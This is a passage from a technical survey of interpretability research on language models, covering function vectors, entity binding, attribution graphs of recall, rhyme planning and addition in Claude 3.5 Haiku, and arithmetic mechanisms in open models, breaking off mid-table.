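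To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts that contained a single word and no examples. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures count only the words that each model got right when given ten examples.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector and 0.3% of the time without it. With the French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

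A function vector seems to trigger computations in later layers rather than carry out the task by itself, since it has much less effect when researchers add it in the late layers. It resembles a function's name in a computer program, which a programmer can pass around and call without copying the code. The computation itself, in this case how GPT-J finds an antonym, remains unexplained.

A simpler possibility is that the vector just makes certain words more likely. When Todd and colleagues decoded the vector for capitals, they got Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the vector for plurals gave them plural nouns. To test this possibility, they built substitute vectors that decoded to the same top 100 words. On antonyms, the substitute produced the correct answer 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original, so the original must contain more than a list of likely outputs. On capitals,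 the substitute reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so such a list may account for much of the effect on tasks like this.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks in a systematic way, it should be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first country, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. From the vectors for these tasks they calculated one for a fourth, naming the capital of the last country:

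last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

The subtraction should cancel "first" and leave "last" and "capital". They did the same for seven other tasks. The results below for GPT-J show how much the success of this method varied:

| Task on the last item | Ten worked examples | Function vector from examples | Vector from addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
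| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

On seven of the eight tasks, the calculated vector did better than one taken directly from examples of the combined task. On three, it also did better than giving the model ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word and transforming it are separate mechanisms, which two vectors can trigger independently. They did not explain why this works for capitals but fails for French.

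### Which heads carry the task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently reported a similar effect in 2023, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They used the model's whole vector at one position, whereas Todd and colleagues used the outputs of selected heads. When Todd and colleagues averaged whole vectors in GPT-J, they reached only 9.5% accuracy on prompts without examples, compared with 57.5% using ten heads. This suggests that most of what the whole vector contains is irrelevant to the task or interferes with it. However, it is not a direct test of Hendel and colleagues' method, because Todd and colleagues added the average to the existing vector and used their own tasks.

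The ten heads mainly attend to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but some of them do not behave like induction heads on other repeated text. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's observation that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads.

Finding these heads by restoring them one at a time takes a lot of computation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a method that needs less, ranking heads by how far their output on a task departs from their average output on ordinary text. When the researchers used different prompts, seven to ten of the ten chosen heads stayed the same.

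*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the original procedure from worked examples to other ways of specifying a task, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies it to relations between objects in pictures.

### Binding identifiers

The facts discussed so far were learned in training, but a text can also state new facts that the model cannot have stored in its weights. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok". Features for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand are not enough, because they do not determine who lives where, just as features for a duck and a capybara do not determine which is on top.

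Feng and Steinhardt found that models solve the problem with *binding identifiers*, vectors that act as labels for each pair:

Alice: f(Alice) + p₁  France: g(France) + q₁
Bob: f(Bob) + p₂  Thailand: g(Thailand) + q₂

The terms f and g represent the people and countries themselves. The vectors p₁ and q₁ label the first pair, and p₂ and q₂ label the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his.

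If this account is right, exchanging the labels on the two countries and changing nothing else should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the labels directly, but they estimated the difference q₂ − q₁ by averaging over 500 passages. In a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, they added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand.

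Accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Exchanging the labels on the people instead had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of labels made the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size changed almost nothing, so the results depend on these particular directions.

The labels seem to be general-purpose. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in passages with three people and three countries with labels from other tasks. The model was then right 71% of the time with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with labels from a task with longer answers. Labels from the original task gave 88%, and guessing would give about 33%. In the Pythia and LLaMA families, the mechanism appeared in all sufficiently large models and worked more reliably in larger ones.

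In at least one case, a question-answering task, the model instead attached the answer directly to the entity. The interventions establish that the labels matter, but not how the model creates them or which heads compare them.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had only two pairs. Later researchers mostly concluded that models retrieve answers by position. On this account, a model identifies that the question concerns, say, the second pair, then fetches the answer from the second pair. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result that changing the words' positions in the text makes little difference, if the labels record a pair's place in the list and not its distance from the start of the text.

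Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position alone does not work well for longer lists. They identified two other mechanisms and designed an experiment in which each would give a different answer. It uses two texts:

Text 1: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
Text 2: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

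The researchers took the model's vector at the last token of text 2, just before it retrieves the answer, and inserted it at the same point in text 1. What the model then answers depends on what the vector contains:

| Mechanism | Information in the inserted vector | Answer in text 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

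When the list contained 20 pairs or larger groups, the positional mechanism dominated only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from nearby groups, as if the model had located the right region of the list but not the exact place.

Transformers need something like the reflexive mechanism because attention only carries information forward through the text. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, so to answer who loves tea, the model has to use a pointer to "Tim" that it stored later in the text. As this explanation predicts, models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and on the lexical one when it came last.

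To test whether the "pointer" to "pie" was simply the answer itself, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the first. The inserted vector did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if it contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they inserted the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each item i in the list a score:

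score(i) = positional curve centred on the indicated place + lexical bonus if i is the matching item + reflexive bonus if i is the item pointed to

The curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted its width and the sizes of the bonuses to the results of their interventions on the small model gemma-2-2b-it. On held-out data, the formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional rule scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely.

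The same three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and two of these models showed them on all ten tasks tested. The formula may also explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text. As the researchers added filler sentences between the pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise.

This is one of the more complete accounts of a general operation in language models, because it predicts a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. It describes how the signals combine but doesn't explain how the model's heads and MLPs produce them.

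### Tracking beliefs and filtering lists

Some questions require more than one retrieval. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which two characters each change the contents of an object without seeing what the other does. For example, Ann fills a jug with milk and Ben fills a cup with tea. A reader must connect a character, an object and its contents to say what Ben thinks is in the cup.

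According to Prakash and colleagues, the model does this in two steps, which they call *lookbacks*. At the word "tea", it stores labels for the second character, the second object and the second contents together. When the question mentions Ben and the cup, the first lookback uses their labels to find this position and retrieves the label for the contents. The second lookback uses that label as a pointer to find the word "tea" itself.

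The researchers studied this mechanism in Llama-3-70B and reported results for two other models, the larger with 405 billion parameters. The stories were much simpler than most situations in which people reason about beliefs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that these experiments used only two or three groups of items and always asked about the last item in a group, the conditions under which retrieval by position works best.

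Models can also select items by a property. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), Sharma, Rogers and colleagues studied tasks such as finding the fruit in a list of mixed objects. They found a few attention heads whose queries encode the criterion, in this case being a fruit. When they moved such a query to a prompt with a different list, the model picked out the fruit there too. In other situations, the model instead marked each item as matching or not while processing the list.

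### Known operations applied to known facts

Most of these operations were already known. Researchers proposed linear relational embeddings more than 20 years before Hernandez and colleagues found them in language models, and programmers have long used pointers, identifiers and filters. The new contribution is evidence that networks learn such operations from text alone and reuse them across tasks. The particular mixture of three retrieval mechanisms may also be new, but people already have other ways to do the same kind of lookup, such as finding who loves tea.

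The relations are even more familiar than the operations, partly because the methods start from relations that someone can already name. Hernandez and colleagues needed a list of countries and their capitals to fit a map for capitals, and researchers need worked examples of a task to build a function vector. Both methods are therefore poorly suited to finding a relation that nobody has noticed.

These maps can, however, reveal facts that a model represents but does not output. Hernandez and colleagues prompted GPT-J with a repeated falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. It gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the map for the relation to the model's vector for the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

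The entity lens comes closer to an open-ended search because nobody has to choose a relation in advance. One version subtracts what a country has in common with other countries, which is meant to bring out associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" for Russia. An unfamiliar association might be a discovery, but researchers would still have to work out what relation lay behind it and whether that relation was true.

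## Attribution graphs of recall and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method for tracing which features led to a model's next word on a single prompt. Researchers do not need to pick a relation or task in advance. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

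### A substitute with readable parts

Individual neurons in a model's MLPs are hard to interpret. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using many more features than the MLP has neurons. Training penalises both prediction errors and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time and each one tends to be easier to interpret.

Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

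features at layer ℓ: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))
copy of the MLP output: ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x is the residual stream, and E and D are matrices that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token. Its copies have an error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers.

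The cross-layer design gives shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer, but it left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

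Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

The replacement is wrong too often to explain the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's copy. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the numbers that rescale the residual stream, using their values from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two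 models work in the same way.

Both corrections leave gaps in the explanation. An error term affects later features, but nothing in the graph explains the error term itself. In one case, Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. The graph showed almost nothing but error terms at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Because the method freezes attention, a graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the main job of an induction head, finding the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On this prompt, the new method explains less than the 2021 analysis of two-layer transformers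 did.

### From contributions to a graph

Once the researchers have frozen these parts, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t becomes the edge between them in the graph:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The first factor is how active s is, and the second is the weight between the two features on this prompt:

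w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · e(t)

The vector d(s,ℓ) is what s adds at layer ℓ, and e(t) is the direction that t reads. J is a Jacobian that describes how the frozen heads and the residual stream carry a vector from where s adds it to where t reads. The sum covers every layer from that of s to the one before t's.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature promoting the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1. A Texas feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2, a feature for naming capitals contributes 0.5, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 2.0, so the feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 0.8 and the "Austin" feature would stay at zero.

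Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues put the sizes of the edges into a matrix A, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and calculate the influence of every node on every other through routes of any length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The pruned attribution graphs include only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of about 500.

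The researchers then group related features by hand into *supernodes*. For example, when the 18-layer model completed the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method worked well enough for all the cases they wanted to describe.

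A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by turning groups of features up or down in that model. Some agreement with the graph is expected because attention stays frozen during the test, so suppressing a feature is almost bound to weaken the features it directly feeds. Effects further along and changes in the model's output are more informative. The researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity before the output changed, and they suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

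In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature, measured over 20 prompts. They also made the same change to the original model and to its corrected replacement. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, so the graphs are better evidence about a feature's immediate effects than about a long chain of steps.

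### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, and that it also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the main route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive connections from Dallas to "Austin".

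When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. We would expect these results if one route identifies the state and another specifies the kind of answer.

The researchers then replaced the middle step. They drew up a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activation.

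The swap shows that the model's answer can depend on the state features. It does not show how much the direct shortcut normally contributes, because researchers often activate the new features well above their usual level in such experiments, which could overwhelm the shortcut. The summary also simplifies what the features represent. One of the Texas features responds mainly to Texas law and government, and a late feature lowers the score of "Austin" just when the model is about to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features of this second kind regulate the model's confidence.

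The 18-layer model recalls facts in a similar way. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has one route from the name to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other route. The graphs divide recall into steps that can run in parallel, whereas the linear maps in the previous section condensed it into one formula.

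### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. In that case, features for sound and meaning would have combined at the last word.

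Much of the circuit for choosing "rabbit" was at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for possible end words there, including "rabbit" and "habit". These features contributed to the choice of "rabbit" several words later and also affected the words in between. For example, in the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like".

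When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" at each position in turn, and this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words. In a separate experiment, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, it wrote a line about shelves "vibrant and green", which makes sense but does not rhyme. This experiment shows that the model can usually build a line around a word it has been made to represent,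 but it is less clear how often it does so unprompted.

These cases are also not representative of the method's results. The researchers estimated that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Planning in other language models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. They and others have looked for planning in models whose weights are public, and most of them divide planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word in advance, and this representation causes the word to appear. In *backward planning*, the same representation also changes the preceding words so that they lead up to the later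 one.

A simple case is the choice between "a" and "an". A writer completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must have "accountant" in mind to choose "an". In the main experiments of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave such sentences to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always produced "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

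Attribution graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated features for the right article. Ablating the planned-word features made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the activity of these features by five often corrected the mistake, but doing the same to randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", the more common article, which the models could choose by default.

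Rhyme gave more mixed results. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line about the carrot to the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. The model generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that both promoted a future word and, when suppressed, changed the words leading up to it, but found none. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma appears to have improvised the kind of couplet that Haiku planned.

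The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature for the "1" that would later specify the second element was already active. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. This makes it hard to classify a whole model as planning or not.

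Hanna and Ameisen found a different procedure in the larger Qwen-3 models. These models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" cause the models to attend to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound. That information promotes a rhyming word.

To test for planning, researchers suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and activated a new one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. This is forward planning, but the new lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", which in a few couplets the model wrote after a feature for "night" was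 already active.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered from one rhyme to another without transcoders, by taking the average difference in activations between lines ending in the two sounds and adding it at a single position. In Gemma2 9B, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

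Maar and colleagues then removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had each model supply the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, a model could produce the right sound more often than chance only if the rest of the second line led up to it. All the models did, which the researchers take as evidence of backward planning even at one billion parameters.

The two studies may disagree partly because their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen may have transferred only part of each rhyme, because their rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them. In Maar and colleagues' test, a line can score above chance even if the model adapts only its last few words. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four worked examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually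 affected the next word only towards the end of the second line. This is planning a few words ahead, as with "in the night", which is less than composing a whole line around "rabbit".

### Where the rhyme is stored

Haiku represented the planned words at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models use the same position. They trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the upcoming rhyme word much better than probes at later positions.

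They then used activation patching: while a model was completing one couplet, they replaced its activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, although with only five pairs of couplets, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In every other model, this had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the rhyme word worked well.

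Those models therefore make little use of the information at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest it may accumulate there simply because the line break attends to the word before it.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word controls which rhyme the model produces in the early layers, and the line break controls it from around layer 30. No single attention head accounts for the transfer. When Ma and Rui replaced only what five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at that position.

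The models that lack this transfer can still rhyme, because they keep attending to the end of the first line. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. A model that attends to the first line's rhyme word as it generates "golden" before "light" is adapting its output to a future word, but it may not have selected "light" in advance.

### Attention, open tools and outside checks

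Later work has addressed some gaps in the original method. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a way to include attention in the graph. The method explains an attention pattern through pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. In the "Aunt Sally" example, such an explanation would need to connect the current "Aunt" with information at "Sally" about the word before it.

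*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), by independent researchers, addresses the same gap. It splits attention scores into contributions from recognisable features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. It applies this method to the heads that filter lists and the labels that bind pairs of items, both described in the previous section.

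The compute needed for training is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder for a two-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and one for a nine-billion-parameter model about 3,800 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing graphs. Its developers used it to train one for the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Hanna and Ameisen used another open library, circuit-tracer, for what they describe as the largest study of feature circuits in open models.

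*CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 for Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2. The score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs scored 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. Even a graph with a high score may show steps that the original model does not follow, because a transcoder can copy an MLP's outputs by a different method.

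Testing the steps requires interventions with suitable controls. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically and compares interventions on these groups with interventions on random sets of features from outside all the groups. The random sets have the same number of features in each layer. If both kinds of intervention changed the output equally, the groups' labels would not explain the effect.

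The planning studies also check the original work, but they test one of its conclusions on other models, not the accuracy of Haiku's graphs. Hanna and Ameisen's study isn't fully independent, since Ameisen is the first author of *Circuit Tracing*. Barez and colleagues still listed "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems in late 2026.

### From separate graphs to an algorithm

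Each graph describes one prompt. The Dallas and Oakland graphs suggest a general rule of finding the state that contains the city and then recalling that state's capital. To show that Haiku follows this rule, researchers would first have to identify the same steps across many cities. This is difficult because transcoders often split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

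Lindsey and colleagues came closer to finding a general procedure when they studied opposites. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. They could also change each part of the task separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku produced a synonym in the language of the prompt it was answering. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or one language with another.

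These experiments suggest a procedure that takes an operation, a word and a language as inputs. The features for the operation seem to play the same role as the function vectors in the previous section, and they also don't explain how the model finds an antonym. The "opposite" features act partly by changing where attention heads attend, a step the graph leaves out.

Recovering a general algorithm also requires finding connections that hold across prompts. Part of the weight between two features is the same on every prompt, and researchers can calculate it directly from the transcoder. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by giving more importance to pairs that are often active together. This made many connections easier to interpret, but the method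 handles inhibition badly because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active alongside it. The method worked best when they considered only features active on addition problems, which the next section covers. A later section describes the same technique in a chess network.

Researchers would then have to specify how the routes combine. For state capitals, they would need to describe how strongly the direct link from Dallas competes with the route through Texas, and when the direct link prevails. A description with those details could predict Haiku's answers, including its mistakes, for cities not used to construct the description. Without those details, a collection of graphs shows that Haiku can use the two-step method, but not for which cities it does.

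People already used both of the procedures that the graphs recovered. They routinely answer a question by first answering a simpler one, and poets have long chosen a rhyme before writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues were surprised to find this rhyme planning in a model trained to predict one token at a time. The facts in the graphs were also familiar, since the researchers had to know that Dallas is in Texas to recognise the intermediate step.

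## Addition and counting in language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how it gets 95. Addition suits this method because there are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot a feature's activity on all of them.

### Two paths to 95

The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" splits the problem into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (A further path estimates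 the size a little more precisely.)

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular pairs of inputs, such as 6 and 9, *lookup-table features*. They also explain why a network needs them. Before the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, its input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second:

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

It follows that

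f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore cannot be computed directly from features for the separate numbers. It needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide.

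To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91. When they suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over about five numbers, as expected if only the size estimate remained.

The lookup feature is also active in text without an explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so the year ends in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time of 6 minutes past the hour.

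This is closer to a general procedure than the graph for Dallas and Austin. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on addition problems, most of the connections between them made sense, and together they formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Other researchers have found similar parts without a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is odd or even.

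A person could use Haiku's method if their estimate were within four of the true sum. People already estimate sums and memorise one-digit additions, but schools do not usually teach them to add by combining the two. The method is therefore at most a new procedure for a task people can already do.

### The method the model describes

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They drew a graph for the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, so the model had not switched to the method it described.

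Their explanation is that the model learned the two abilities differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but its method of adding developed because that method produced correct predictions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model's account of its own reasoning comes from a separate computation, which may never use the information that led to the answer. The model could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Reading more of its explanations cannot show whether this has happened, so researchers have to examine the model's computation.

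*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make such explanations more accurate, and whether a model can explain itself better than other models can explain it. For now, asking a model how it does something is not a reliable way to recover its algorithm, though the answer may still be useful, since carrying the 1 is a valid way to add.

### Many rules of thumb

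In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They used only problems in which each number, including the answer, is a single token, which in Llama 3 means numbers up to 1,000.

Activation patching in the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get most answers right.

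Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active on 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. The answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons raise its score, and no single neuron determines the result. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

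They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule that they had defined in advance. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because other rules also contributed to each answer, and because some neurons failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern.

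In Pythia, the same kind of mechanism already accounted for most correct answers at the earliest point in training when the model was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that this mechanism had replaced an earlier method or that a more general algorithm was replacing it.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

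A Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. There was also a component that increased steadily with the number. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the vector for a number a as a generalised helix with several circles:

vector(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

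The matrix C maps these nine quantities into the residual stream. To test the formula, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on the new sum, and replaced the new number's vector with the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score 86% as much as inserting the original number's real vector did. With a polynomial of the same number of terms in place of the helix, the figure was only 37%.

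They proposed that the models add by the clock algorithm, rotating each circle by the second number. For 36 + 59, the rotations would be:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
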